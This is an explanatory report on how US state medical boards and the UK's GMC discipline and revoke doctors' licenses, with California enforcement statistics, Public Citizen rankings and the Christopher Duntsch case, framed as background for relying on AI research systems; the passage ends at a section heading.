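# Track record of medical board discipline and license revocation, and what it implies for withdrawing trust from AI researchers

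## How a doctor's license is taken away

When a public regulator revokes a doctor's license, the doctor can no longer legally practice medicine. In the United States, the regulator is a state medical board, which licenses doctors in that state and can later restrict or revoke their licenses. In the United Kingdom, it is the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps one register for the whole country. Regulators rarely use this power, and usually do so years after the first complaint.

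People who plan to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, meaning AI systems that do research, often say they could stop relying on them if that trust proved misplaced. Medical regulators have held a similar power over doctors for more than a century, and their record shows how it works in practice.

### The license and the hospital

A license allows a doctor to practice anywhere in the state that issued it, but to work in a particular hospital the doctor also needs privileges, which are that hospital's permission to treat patients there. A hospital that loses confidence in a surgeon can suspend or end those privileges, much as an employer can dismiss someone. The surgeon keeps the license, and another hospital may then grant the surgeon privileges.

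Only the state medical board can bar a doctor from practicing anywhere in the state, and its order doesn't apply in other states. A doctor with licenses in three states can lose one and keep practicing under the other two until those boards act. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* describes the federation's alert service, which notifies a board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of its doctors. The notified board can then open its own case.

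A doctor can lose hospital privileges but keep his license, as the Virginia surgeon Javaid Perwaiz did. *Protecting Patients from Physicians Who Inflict Harm* (Pendo, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) recounts that a hospital revoked his privileges, and that in 1984 the Virginia board found he had performed more than a dozen unnecessary hysterectomies. The board censured him for bad record keeping and for poor judgment over a sexual relationship with a patient, but let him keep his license. He continued operating until prosecutors charged him in 2019.

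Malpractice suits and criminal trials are also separate from board discipline. The plaintiff in a malpractice suit seeks money for care below the accepted standard, a prosecutor seeks punishment, and the board decides only about the license. One operation can lead to all three. The Federation of State Medical Boards cautions against using malpractice payments to measure competence, partly because insurers sometimes settle without asking the doctor or establishing fault.

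### Who sits on a board, and who pays

Pendo and colleagues counted 71 boards in the states, the District of Columbia and the territories; some states have a second board for osteopathic doctors, who train in separate schools. The smallest boards have five members and the largest 21. Most members are volunteer doctors, with some members of the public beside them, and in most states the governor appoints them. State medical societies, which represent doctors, often suggest the candidates. The Federation recommends that the public hold a quarter of the seats, according to McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*

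California's board goes well beyond that, with eight doctors and seven public members. The governor appoints thirteen of the fifteen, and the two houses of the legislature choose one each. In the Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), doctors' license renewal fees account for about $77 million of $97.5 million in revenue, and enforcement takes up roughly 77 percent of spending. The profession therefore supplies most of the money and, on most boards, most of the votes, but the rules come from the state legislature, in a law called the medical practice act, and from the courts.

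### From complaint to court

A case usually begins with a complaint. Patients and their families send most complaints, and hospitals, insurers, police and other boards send the rest. Boards can act only on the complaints they receive, as McIntosh and colleagues point out, and most of the public doesn't know the boards exist.

Board staff first close complaints about people the board does not license, such as nurses, along with duplicates and complaints that describe no violation. If a complaint concerns treatment, staff need the patient's medical records. California's board must generally get the patient's consent before it asks the doctor for them, according to a California Senate background paper (2022). A medical consultant, typically a doctor the board pays by the hour, then reads the file and advises whether the complaint needs a formal investigation.

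Investigators gather records and interview the people involved. According to the Medical Board of California's *Sunset Review Report 2022* (2022), California divides this work between sworn peace officers in the state's Department of Consumer Affairs and the board's own investigators, who are not peace officers. Because neither group can judge whether a surgeon's technique was acceptable, the board asks an expert reviewer, a practicing doctor who is preferably from the same specialty. Reviewers must hold specialty certification, have no disciplinary history or open complaints, and be willing to testify.

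If the evidence looks strong enough, the board refers the case to the state Attorney General's office for formal charges, which California calls an accusation. The accusation is public and is often patients' first chance to learn of the case.

The doctor and the board may settle at any time before the hearing ends. In a settlement, the doctor accepts a sanction and the board avoids the expense of proving its case. If they don't settle, the case is decided after a hearing before the board, some of its members, or an administrative law judge (a judge who decides disputes between people and government agencies). The doctor can present evidence and question opposing witnesses. In California, the judge writes a proposed decision and the board decides whether to adopt it. The final order goes on the doctor's public record.

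A doctor who loses can appeal to a state court. Pendo and colleagues write that courts usually review the board's order without retrying the case. The court upholds the order if substantial evidence supports it, but can overturn an order that the board reached unfairly. Delay can count as unfairness. Horty Springer's *State Licensure*, a law firm's digest of rulings, reports a 2005 case in which a Texas appeals court found that the board had violated an ophthalmologist's rights by waiting 13 years to prosecute a patient's complaint of improper touching. The court found a second patient's complaint timely.

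### What a board can order

The outcomes can be ranked by severity. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by Oshel and Steinbrook from the consumer group Public Citizen, counts an action as serious if it clearly limits the doctor's ability to practice. The last column of the table uses this definition.

| Outcome, mildest first | What it does | Serious, by Public Citizen's count? |
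|---|---|---|
| Letter of concern | Warns the doctor, usually in private | No |
| Public reprimand | Warns the doctor on the public record | No |
| Probation | Lets practice continue under monitoring or conditions | No |
| Restriction | Bars part of the doctor's practice, such as prescribing | Yes |
| Suspension | Bars all practice for a time, or until the doctor meets conditions | Yes |
| Surrender | Ends the license by the doctor's own act | Yes, if the board was investigating |
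| Revocation | Ends the license by the board's order | Yes |

Oshel and Steinbrook place probation below the line because they judge that boards cannot enforce most of its conditions. Their example is a rule requiring a chaperone at pelvic examinations, since only someone in the room can know whether the doctor obeyed it.

Surrendering a license is among the most severe outcomes, even though it sounds voluntary. A doctor who surrenders a license while charges are pending has to stop practicing, just as after a revocation, and neither side has to go through a hearing. In the year to June 2025, California's board recorded 88 surrenders in disciplinary and probation cases and 38 revocations, so counting only revocations would miss most of the doctors who lost their licenses.

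In either case, California doctors can petition for reinstatement after a waiting period. The board granted four petitions that year and denied one.

A board can discipline the same doctor several times before revoking his license. At least 17 patients accused Philip Leonard, a Texas neurologist, of sexual misconduct. McIntosh and colleagues report that the Texas board temporarily suspended his license in March 2003, and in December 2004 barred him from contact with female patients for ten years. It let him treat women again in 2014. A male patient complained in 2015, and Leonard lost his license in 2018. A former president of the board explained that it could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid an expensive appeal. This suggests that one reason boards stop short of revocation is that harsher penalties cost more to defend.

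### Stopping a doctor before the case is over

Because a full case takes so long, boards can suspend a doctor's right to practice before the charges are decided. This is called interim, summary, or emergency suspension. The usual test is imminent danger to the public. The Federation of State Medical Boards gives sexual misconduct and impairment by drugs or alcohol as typical grounds.

In California, an administrative law judge decides whether to order an immediate ban, using a test in the state's Government Code much like the one for a preliminary injunction. The board must show a reasonable probability that it will win the eventual case, and the likely injury to the public from waiting must outweigh the likely injury to the doctor from the ban. Past harm alone is not enough, because the judge must weigh what the doctor may do next.

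Impairment is easier to show quickly than bad surgery, and California's suspension orders are consistent with that. The Medical Board of California lists 56 interim and other suspension orders by type of case for the year to June 2025. Of these, 28 concerned a doctor's illness or use of drugs or alcohol, and eight concerned negligence or incompetence.

Boards sometimes act on another agency's finding instead. In 2006, the federal Drug Enforcement Administration suspended the registration that let Paul Volkman, an Ohio pain doctor, prescribe controlled drugs. The Ohio board suspended his license on that basis, then revoked it in December 2008.

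### How much proof a board needs

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a regulator may act. American medical boards use two standards. Under preponderance of the evidence, the board must find it more likely than not that the violation happened. Under clear and convincing evidence, the violation must be "highly probable or reasonably certain", as Pendo and colleagues put it. Both standards demand less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is the criminal standard.

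Suppose a patient reports that a doctor touched her sexually during an examination, with nobody else in the room. She told her sister the same evening, and her account has stayed consistent. The doctor denies it, and his notes from that day describe an ordinary visit. A panel might believe her and put the chance that she is right at about 65 percent. That would be enough to find a violation under the preponderance standard, but not under the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. The law sets no percentage for the higher standard, but 65 percent would be hard to call highly probable. A matching account from a second patient who didn't know the first might well be enough, but the board would have to wait for that patient to come forward.

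Most states use the lower standard, preponderance of the evidence. Pendo and colleagues found 35 that apply it to all or some violations, and 13 that require clear and convincing evidence for at least some. The Medical Board of California's *2026 Sunset Report Legislative Proposals* (2026) cites a Federation count in which 52 of 67 boards use preponderance for at least some violations. Texas and New York are among them. California, Washington and Wyoming require clear and convincing evidence, as does Arizona except in cases of sexual misconduct. Florida and South Dakota require the higher standard only for revocation, so a Florida board can reprimand a doctor on evidence too weak to revoke the license.

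California's rule dates from a 1982 appeal, *Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance*, in which the court held that revoking or suspending a license takes "clear and convincing proof to a reasonable certainty". The Medical Board of California (2021) quoted that passage when it asked the legislature for the lower standard. The board asked again in 2022, without success. In August 2026 its staff proposed another request, arguing that the rule makes cases slower and more expensive than in most of the country.

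The argument for the higher standard is that a doctor has a lot to lose and that the board is more likely to make mistakes because it investigates, prosecutes and decides, as Wyoming's supreme court noted. According to a Federalist Society article, Washington's supreme court reasoned the same way in 2001 and put little faith in later review by a judge, which it called "high on deference but low on correction of errors". But most courts that have considered the question accept the lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, as fair. The higher standard protects more blameless doctors from losing their careers but leaves some dangerous doctors at work.

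### The national file

Doctors could once escape a bad record by moving, because a license applied in only one state and privileges at only one hospital. Congress responded with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which led to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a confidential federal database that began collecting reports in September 1990. By the end of 2021, it held more than 1.6 million reports on about 833,000 practitioners, according to NPDB figures.

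Insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on a practitioner's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, and medical boards must report disciplinary actions that concern competence or conduct. The Data Bank's *NPDB Guidebook* (2001) gives both 30 days to report. Under the Data Bank's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, a hospital must report an action over competence or conduct only if it affects the doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, so shorter suspensions do not appear in the doctor's file.

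A doctor cannot always avoid being reported by resigning. A hospital must report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation, or in return for the hospital not investigating. The National Practitioner Data Bank considers an investigation to begin with the first targeted inquiry, even if the doctor does not know about it. But an investigation alone is not reportable, and neither is a resignation before any inquiry begins, unless the doctor resigned in return for the hospital not investigating.

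States add their own reporting duties. California hospitals report directly to the medical board. For the most serious allegations, they must report within 15 days of a recommendation to discipline the doctor, before any hearing. Willfully failing to report carries a penalty of up to $100,000 in California, while the maximum in Wyoming is $100.

Hospitals must check the file when a doctor applies to join the staff, and at least every two years after that. Checking is optional for medical boards and for other health care organizations with a formal system for reviewing their doctors. Patients cannot see the file, and researchers get a version without names.

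### The British system

In Britain the GMC investigates complaints about doctors and brings the serious cases to a separate body, the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which has heard them since 2012. The GMC funds the service, but the tribunals make their own decisions. A tribunal normally has three members, including at least one doctor and one non-doctor. It first decides the facts on the civil standard of proof, preponderance, which the British call the balance of probabilities. Until 2008 the GMC had to meet the criminal standard. The tribunal then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practice is impaired at the time of the hearing, so a doctor who made a grave mistake but has since corrected the problem may keep working. If it finds impairment, it can impose conditions, suspend the doctor for up to a year, or order erasure from the register, the British term for revocation.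 An interim tribunal can suspend a doctor during the investigation, initially for up to 18 months. Doctors can appeal to the courts, and an erased doctor must wait five years before applying to return to the register.

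## How often licenses are removed, and how long it takes

California's medical board licenses more doctors than any other board in the country. In the year to June 2026 it received 12,047 complaints about them, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). That year it revoked 40 licenses and accepted the surrender of 90 more, so 130 doctors lost the right to practice in the state. The board put another 121 on probation and publicly reprimanded 118. These figures exclude osteopathic doctors, who have a separate state board.

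The Medical Board of California had 155,303 active licenses in June 2025, according to its annual report. In the latest year, the board removed about 0.84 licenses per 1,000 active licenses, or one in 1,200. Revocations alone were 0.26 per 1,000. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.84 per 1,000, a doctor's risk over a 35-year career would be about 3 percent, though the yearly risk surely varies with age and specialty.

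| Year to June | Complaints | Revoked | Surrendered | Probation | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9,943 | 36 | 106 | 156 | 118 |
| 2023 | 9,521 | 36 | 89 | 153 | 76 |
| 2024 | 9,715 | 23 | 102 | 137 | 97 |
| 2025 | 9,707 | 37 | 88 | 126 | 98 |
| 2026 | 12,047 | 40 | 90 | 121 | 118 |

(The annual report has 38 revocations for the year to June 2025, one more than the enforcement summary.)

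Over all five years there were 647 removals and 50,933 complaints, or one removal for every 79 complaints. This ratio is rough, because one doctor can draw several complaints, but it is fairer than the ratio for 2026 alone, which is one in 93 (130 removals and 12,047 complaints). A case that ends in removal takes about three years, so most of the doctors removed in 2026 were the subject of complaints from around 2023. Complaints rose 24 percent in 2026, and most of that year's complaints have not had time to result in a removal. It won't be clear until about 2029 whether the increase leads to more removals.

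### How complaints thin out

The board's complaint unit closes most complaints without sending them to investigators. In the year to June 2025 it handled 8,789 complaints. It closed 7,584, sent 1,012 to investigators, and sent the rest to the staff who issue citations and fines. The board could not have pursued about a third of the closed complaints, mostly because they were duplicates or outside its authority. Staff found no violation in 1,489 of the closed complaints and too little evidence in 1,601.

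The last large group is the 1,439 complaints, 19 percent of the total, that the board closed because the person who complained never answered its letters. The board generally needs consent to see the records, so a patient's silence can end a case whether or not the doctor did anything wrong. In January 2025 the board opened a unit to interview people who complain about their care. By June 2026 its staff had invited 2,051 of them and completed 1,331 interviews.

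Investigators closed 1,156 cases in the year to June 2025 and referred 445 to the Attorney General. The board filed 239 accusations, which are its formal charges. The steepest drop in numbers comes earlier, before an investigator opens a case. These counts cover different complaints at different stages, so they can't be used to calculate the odds for any one complaint.

Even doctors the board disciplines usually keep their licenses. In the year to June 2025, 44 of the board's 136 actions for gross negligence or incompetence ended a license, as did 10 of its 21 actions for sexual misconduct. Five of the other sexual misconduct cases ended in a public reprimand.

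Of the 126 doctors who lost their licenses that year, 42 were already on probation. In a third of removals, then, the board had previously found a violation and let the doctor keep practicing under conditions. Those removals took longer from the first complaint than the board's timings show, because the board times each new case separately.

### Three years, stage by stage

In the year to June 2026, cases that went through both the board and the Attorney General's office took an average of 1,131 days (3.1 years) from start to finish. The median was almost the same, at 1,142 days, so the average reflects a typical case rather than a few extreme ones.

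| Stage | Average days | Median days | Cases that the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint review | 162 | 43 | All complaints leaving the complaint unit, including those it closed |
| Investigation by the board's own investigators | 356 | 275 | Cases this unit closed or referred |
| Investigation by sworn officers | 549 | 536 | Cases this unit closed or referred, plus the board's own review afterward |
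| Preparing formal charges | 99 | 84 | Cases that led to charges |
| From charges to final outcome | 349 | 314 | Charged cases that ended during the year |
| **Whole process** | **1,131** | **1,142** | Cases that went through both board and Attorney General |

The average times for the stages don't add up to the total. A case normally goes to only one of the two investigating units, and the averages sum to 1,159 days along the sworn officers' route and 966 along the other. Neither sum is meaningful, because each average covers a different set of cases. The complaint review average, for example, comes mostly from complaints that went no further, half of which left review within 43 days. Cases that ended in 2026 also went through complaint review years earlier, when that stage was faster.

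Investigation is the longest stage. Investigations by sworn officers average 549 days, including about 95 days waiting for the board to review the finished file and choose an outcome. On July 1, 2026, 297 completed investigations were awaiting a decision, up from 159 three months earlier.

The length of an investigation also varies by type of case. Investigations by the sworn officers averaged 602 days for inappropriate prescribing, 450 for gross negligence or incompetence, and 431 for sexual misconduct. They averaged 263 days when a court had already convicted the doctor of a crime, presumably because much of the evidence already existed. These differences should be treated as rough, because the overall average of 549 days is higher than the average for every type except prescribing. That would be odd unless most of the cases involved prescribing, and prescribing cases make up a small share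 of the board's disciplinary actions.

The total time has fallen from a peak of 1,343 days in the year to June 2023. Most of the reduction came after cases reached the Attorney General, where the average fell from 577 days to 443. But complaint review, at the start of the process, now takes 162 days on average, up from 98 in the year to June 2022.

The backlog there has also grown. On July 1, 2026, the complaint unit had 8,113 pending complaints, 2,167 of which had been waiting a year or more. The average covers only finished cases, so none of these complaints affects it yet. If some of them turn out to be serious, the total may climb again in a few years.

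All of these timings start when the board receives a complaint. They leave out any time a doctor spent harming patients before anyone told the board, and that time can be longer than the case itself.

### Suspension while the case is open

For most of those three years, the doctor can keep seeing patients unless the board obtains an interim suspension. In the year to June 2025, the board obtained 30 interim suspensions, up from 13 the year before, and filed 239 accusations. That is about one suspension for every eight accusations, though the comparison is loose because a judge can suspend a doctor before the board files an accusation.

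The board also recorded 26 other suspension orders and restrictions, but most were triggered by an earlier event. Twelve were against doctors who had broken the terms of their probation or an earlier suspension. Six were automatic, and five followed a suspension in another state.

State law gives priority to certain cases, including negligence that kills or seriously injures a patient. Twelve of the board's final disciplinary actions that year fell into that category, but none of the 30 interim suspensions did. The board does sometimes obtain a suspension over negligence, but it seems to do so less often when the patient died or was seriously injured. One plausible reason is that interpreting a death during surgery requires an expert and a full set of records.

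### The national count

No federal agency ranks medical boards by how often they discipline doctors. The best-known rankings come from the consumer group Public Citizen, which has published them for many years. The latest, issued in November 2026, covers 2023 to 2025, and Teegardin (2026) gives the main results in *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation*. Alaska, Ohio and Alabama had the highest rates of serious disciplinary action, and Indiana had the lowest. Georgia was second to last, averaging 13.3 serious actions a year among about 55,000 licensed doctors, or roughly 0.24 per 1,000. Georgia would need to take six times as many to match Alaska's rate.

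In the edition for 2021 to 2023, Oshel and Steinbrook used the research version of the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) to count each board's reports of serious actions. A report that listed several serious actions, such as a suspension and a restriction, counted only once. They averaged the counts over the three years, divided by the number of doctors each board licensed in 2022, and left boards with fewer than 5,000 licensees out of the ranking. The latest edition keeps the three-year average but ranks the 50 states and the District of Columbia instead of the earlier edition's 54 separate boards.

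According to the 2021–2023 edition, all 64 boards took a total of 1,196 serious actions in 2023. Over the three years, they averaged 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 licenses, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. A doctor licensed in three states counts three times in the boards' combined total of about 1.54 million licenses.

| Board | Doctors licensed, 2022 | Serious actions a year, 2021–2023 | Rate per 1,000 |
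|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 53,110 | 97 | 1.82 |
| Alaska | 5,540 | 5 | 0.90 |
| California (non-osteopathic) | 155,684 | 113 | 0.73 |
| Pennsylvania (non-osteopathic) | 55,824 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Georgia | 41,659 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Indiana | 32,017 | 5 | 0.17 |

Ohio's rate of serious actions was almost eleven times that of neighboring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook calculate that if every board had acted as often as Ohio's, the boards would have taken 2,803 serious actions in 2023.

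### Doctors whom boards never disciplined

A discipline rate doesn't show whether boards are disciplining the right doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook therefore ran two further tests using NPDB data, each starting with doctors someone else had already raised concerns about.

Between 1990 and the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had five or more malpractice payments. Their payment records were worse than those of well over 99 percent of the profession, yet 75 percent of them had never received any board action, not even a reprimand.

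Malpractice payments are an imprecise measure of how good a doctor is, though, because they depend heavily on specialty. In the year to June 2025, the Medical Board of California received 14 reports of malpractice settlements in neurosurgery, which has 761 certified doctors in the state, and three in psychiatry, which has 10,760. The rate for neurosurgery was more than 60 times as high, but neurosurgeons are surely not 60 times as careless. An obstetrician or a brain surgeon with a long career may have several payments on record without being a bad doctor. The 75 percent is therefore too high to read as a share of dangerous doctors whom boards missed, but it is hard to believe that none of those 7,400 or so doctors warranted even a reprimand.

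Their other test is stronger because it relies on the judgment of colleagues who had reviewed each doctor. Hospitals and similar organizations had reported 17,054 doctors for actions that limited their privileges for more than 30 days. Of these doctors, 48.2 percent had no board action on record. Hospitals had judged 933 of the 17,054 to be an immediate threat to health or safety, and about 430 of those 933 (45.9 percent) had never had any action against their license.

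The gap may have innocent explanations. A doctor may retire or die after losing privileges, or the hospital may have been wrong or acted out of rivalry. In a state with a high standard of proof, evidence that was enough for a hospital may not be enough for the board to act against a license. Slow board proceedings can't explain much of the gap. The records go back 33 years, so if reports arrived evenly, only about a tenth would be less than three years old and perhaps still in process.

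Public Citizen got a similar result when it ran the same test in 2011. It found that 5,887 doctors, about 55 percent of those disciplined by hospitals, had faced no board action. Common Dreams (2011) reports that the group's Sidney Wolfe asked why boards had not acted against 220 doctors whom peer reviewers had found to be an immediate threat. The share of hospital-disciplined doctors without any board action has since fallen a little, but their number has grown to more than 8,000.

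Part of the problem may be that some boards don't check the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). For $2.50 per doctor a year, a board can enroll its doctors and be alerted within 24 hours of any new report on them. According to Oshel and Steinbrook, 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in 2023, and seven of those hadn't looked up any names either.

Medical boards do not always act quickly after learning that a hospital has disciplined a doctor. California's hospitals, medical groups and health plans sent the state board 127 reports of discipline for medical reasons in the year to June 2025. By the end of that year, the board had filed an accusation in one case and closed 41. The other 85 were still pending.

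### Gaps in the record

Some of Public Citizen's rankings depend on very small counts. Alaska's board took five serious actions in 2021, two in 2022 and eight in 2023, for a total of 15. If such cases turn up at random, a count of 15 will typically be off by about four in either direction (the square root of the count). Four more actions would have moved Alaska from 15th place to about tenth, and four fewer would have moved it to about 28th.

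Alaska's rank has varied widely. It was first in the 2009 edition (Claims Journal, 2009), 26th for 2019–2021, 15th for 2021–2023, and first again in November 2026. With ten actions a year instead of five, it would have matched Ohio's rate in 2021–2023. Alaska's rank is therefore weak evidence that its board is diligent, though it may well be.

Indiana's board took 16 serious actions in three years. At Ohio's rate, it would have taken about 175, a difference too large to be chance.

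A bigger worry is that the NPDB may not contain every action boards take. Pennsylvania's main board reported 84 serious actions in 2017. The number fell every year after that, to 30 in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. The state's separate osteopathic board reported 20 in 2017 and none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook found the main board's zero strange enough to check with the NPDB, which confirmed that the board had reported no new serious actions that year and listed all of Pennsylvania's boards as meeting their reporting duties. But Pennsylvania's own report for 2023 lists revocations.

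At least one of these records must be incomplete, or the two must count different things. Two boards in one state are unlikely to have stopped disciplining doctors in the same year, so a reporting failure seems more likely than both boards suddenly becoming lenient. A reporting failure would also be worse in one respect, because hospitals and boards in other states wouldn't find the missing revocations when they checked the NPDB.

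California seems to have a similar but smaller discrepancy. Oshel and Steinbrook counted 94 serious actions by its main board in 2023. The board counted 125 revocations and surrenders in each of the years to June 2023 and June 2024, excluding suspensions.

The method may explain the difference. To avoid counting a case twice, Oshel and Steinbrook left out reports that revise an earlier action, and they accepted that this would miss the "rare cases" in which a board replaces a mild action with a serious one. Such cases are common in California, where 44 of the 125 doctors who lost their licenses in the year to June 2024 were already on probation. If the board filed those removals as revisions, the ranking missed them and would also undercount serious actions by any other board that tends to try probation first.

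The same caution applies to the national totals. Discipline may have become rarer, but by less than the published figures suggest. Serious actions fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023, a drop of 293, and Pennsylvania's two boards account for 104 of that. Boards also report late. After Public Citizen first counted the 2021 actions, eleven boards added about 100 more, including 26 from New York and 19 from Wisconsin. The 2023 figure comes from a file that closed in March 2024, so the count has probably risen since.

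The definition of serious discipline affects the rates even more than missing reports do. The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* gives California's rate as 2.36 serious actions per 1,000 doctors in a year, based on an older edition of the ranking that counted probation as serious. The state's latest figures give about 1.6 per 1,000 with probation included and 0.84 for removals alone. A discipline rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes probation.

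### What a low rate means

Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are, on the whole, no worse in one state than in another. If so, differences in the rate of discipline must come from the boards. According to The Hospitalist, Oshel attributes these differences to the fact that some boards enforce the law less strictly, that doctors dominate them, and that many are short of money.

The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether it holds. A state might have a low rate because its hospitals hire carefully, or because its board corrects doctors early with private letters and extra training that don't count as discipline. These practices could easily explain the whole difference between two states in the middle of the table, with rates of 0.6 and 0.8, but they can't plausibly explain an elevenfold difference between two neighboring states. Informal correction is also a poor explanation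 for the results of the test based on hospital reports, because a doctor whom colleagues consider an immediate threat needs more than a private letter.

A deeper problem with using the rankings to measure safety is that nobody knows the right rate. Kentucky's board took 2.29 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year in 2017–2019, more than Ohio's did later, and Oshel and Steinbrook write that no evidence shows even that rate is enough. There is also no evidence that it isn't too high, and a board could rise in the rankings by revoking the licenses of competent doctors.

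Figures on harm to patients don't show how many doctors boards ought to remove. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a federal study which estimated that 59,000 hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, suffered preventable harm in one month of 2008. Nearly half of those cases involved substandard care. All the boards together take about 100 serious actions a month. But much of the harm came from delays and ordinary mistakes, which taking away licenses would do little to prevent.

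The boards have not defended themselves much on these grounds. Wisconsin's board welcomed the 2019–2021 edition of the ranking, as one would expect from a board near the top. Its chair called the ranking an important measurement in a statement from the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients* (2023).

Georgia's reply is more telling because its board had reason to attack the method, yet its executive director, Jason Jones, did not argue that Georgia's doctors are better than Ohio's or that the board corrects them quietly. He told Teegardin that the board takes "every complaint and action seriously" but that its legal and investigative staff had not kept pace with the number of cases, creating a backlog. Jones plans to ask the legislature for 25 more positions. *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop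 doctors* (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026) had already traced much of the problem to money. *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients* (Fischer, 2026) reported a recent audit's finding that slow handling of complaints was putting patients at risk in Arizona, even though the state's main board ranked 11th in 2021–2023 on how often it acts.

*Learning from Leading Peers* (2025), in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, starts from the fact that medical boards vary in how often they take severe action against doctors who harm patients. Earlier work with the boards produced 56 recommendations for protecting the public from the worst offenders, but most boards have been slow to adopt them.

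## Christopher Duntsch: a surgeon whom hospitals let go without reporting

Christopher Duntsch practiced as a neurosurgeon around Dallas for about two years, until June 2013. *Taking down Dr. Death* (Martin, Lambert and Shughart, 2017), written by the prosecutors who tried him, reports that he had 38 patients at four hospitals and clinics. He injured 33 of them, and two died. ProPublica's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* reports 37 patients and the same numbers of injuries and deaths. Two hospitals had stopped him from operating by July 2012, but the Texas Medical Board didn't suspend his license until 11 months later.

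### What his training program knew

Duntsch trained at the University of Tennessee in Memphis, where he also co-founded DiscGenics, a stem-cell company that two of his supervisors invested in. During his residency, an anonymous woman complained that he was using drugs before seeing patients. When the university asked him to take a drug test, he disappeared for several days. After he came back, the university sent him to a program for impaired doctors and supervised him closely for the rest of his training.

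Frederick Boop, the head of neurosurgery, gave this account in a 2012 phone call that the Dallas spine surgeon Robert Henderson recorded. According to D Magazine, Boop also told Henderson that the university had refused to show him Duntsch's personnel file and would tell him only that Duntsch was "fine".

The references sent to Dallas praised Duntsch highly. In 2010 Boop faxed a recommendation to Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, a suburban hospital, rating his skills "good" or "excellent". Jon Robertson, a supervisor, family friend and investor in DiscGenics, praised his work ethic. Martin and colleagues suggest that the supervisors' financial interest may explain their endorsements.

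Duntsch had also done very little surgery. A neurosurgery resident normally performs about 1,000 operations. Prosecutors subpoenaed records from every hospital on Duntsch's résumé and found that he had done fewer than 100 during his residency and a further year of specialist training. An employer could presumably have asked for the same count in 2011.

### Baylor's clean letter

In May 2011 Duntsch signed a $600,000-a-year contract with a Dallas spine practice, and by November he had privileges at Baylor. The practice soon fired him, allegedly because he had flown to Las Vegas and left a patient without cover, which he denied. He kept his privileges at Baylor.

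Duntsch's first 11 operations attracted little notice, although most involved some complication. On December 30 he operated on Lee Passmore, with the surgeon Mark Hoyle assisting. Hoyle testified that he physically stopped Duntsch from working in a pool of blood beside the spinal cord (Justice Lang, 2018, appeals court opinion in *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas*). He told Duntsch that he was "incredibly dangerous" and canceled the three other operations they had scheduled together. This protected Hoyle's own patients, but Duntsch could still find another surgeon to assist him.

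Duntsch's next patient, Barry Morguloff, came out of surgery in January 2012 with permanent nerve damage. On February 2 Duntsch operated on a childhood friend, Jerry Summers, who woke up unable to move his arms or legs. Summers told nurses that he and Duntsch had taken cocaine the night before the surgery. Martin and colleagues write that this claim finally got the hospital's attention. Summers admitted in 2017 that he had made it up because he felt Duntsch had abandoned him.

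Baylor's peer review committee, a group of doctors who examine colleagues' cases in confidence, asked Duntsch not to schedule surgery for two weeks. He tested negative for drugs. About three weeks later the hospital let him operate again, before an outside review of Summers's surgery was finished, and the committee asked him to limit himself to minor procedures. His first patient was Kellie Martin, who needed a common back operation that kills fewer than one patient in 10,000. On March 12 Duntsch cut a major blood vessel and she bled to death.

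Baylor's senior doctors found Duntsch at fault in both cases and recommended reporting him to the Texas Medical Board. The hospital told him he would never operate there again, and about a month after Martin's death it refused his request to restore his privileges. He resigned on April 20, 2012.

Baylor did not report him to the board or the NPDB. Instead, it gave him a letter that his lawyer had negotiated, in which it stated that "all areas of concern with regard to Christopher D. Duntsch have been closed" and that it had never suspended or restricted his privileges.

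### Resigning to stay out of the file

Baylor probably had a duty to report Duntsch to the NPDB, because resigning under investigation doesn't end that duty. Before Duntsch resigned, Baylor had reviewed two of his operations, blamed him for both outcomes and refused to let him return. ProPublica concludes that Baylor didn't have to report him, because he left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days.

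Baylor might have argued that its investigation was over by then and that Duntsch had agreed to every earlier limit on his work, but he had not agreed to the refusal in April. The 30-day limit is also a weak defense, because he performed no surgery at Baylor in the 39 days between Martin's death and his resignation. His formal leave may have started after the day she died, so its exact length is uncertain.

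Duntsch's file stayed empty, whether Baylor broke the reporting rule or found a gap in it. A hospital can try the same with any doctor it wants gone by reaching a private conclusion, imposing no formal penalty, and letting the doctor resign.

Hospitals had a financial incentive not to report Duntsch. Kay Van Wey, a lawyer who represented 14 of his patients, pointed out that a surgeon who couldn't find work after a bad report might sue the hospital for $2 million for each year of lost income. Lawsuits from patients were less of a threat, because Texas had capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 in most malpractice cases, and a patient who sued a hospital for granting privileges to a dangerous doctor had to prove malice. Public Citizen found that about half of American hospitals had never reported a doctor to the NPDB in the 19 years to 2009. Some of them may have had nobody to report,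 but it is very unlikely that this was true of all of them.

State health authorities fined Baylor $100,000 in December 2014 for failing to report Duntsch. They withdrew the fine a year later and would not explain why. Baylor told D Magazine that it hadn't complained to the medical board because it knew someone else already had.

### The next hospitals

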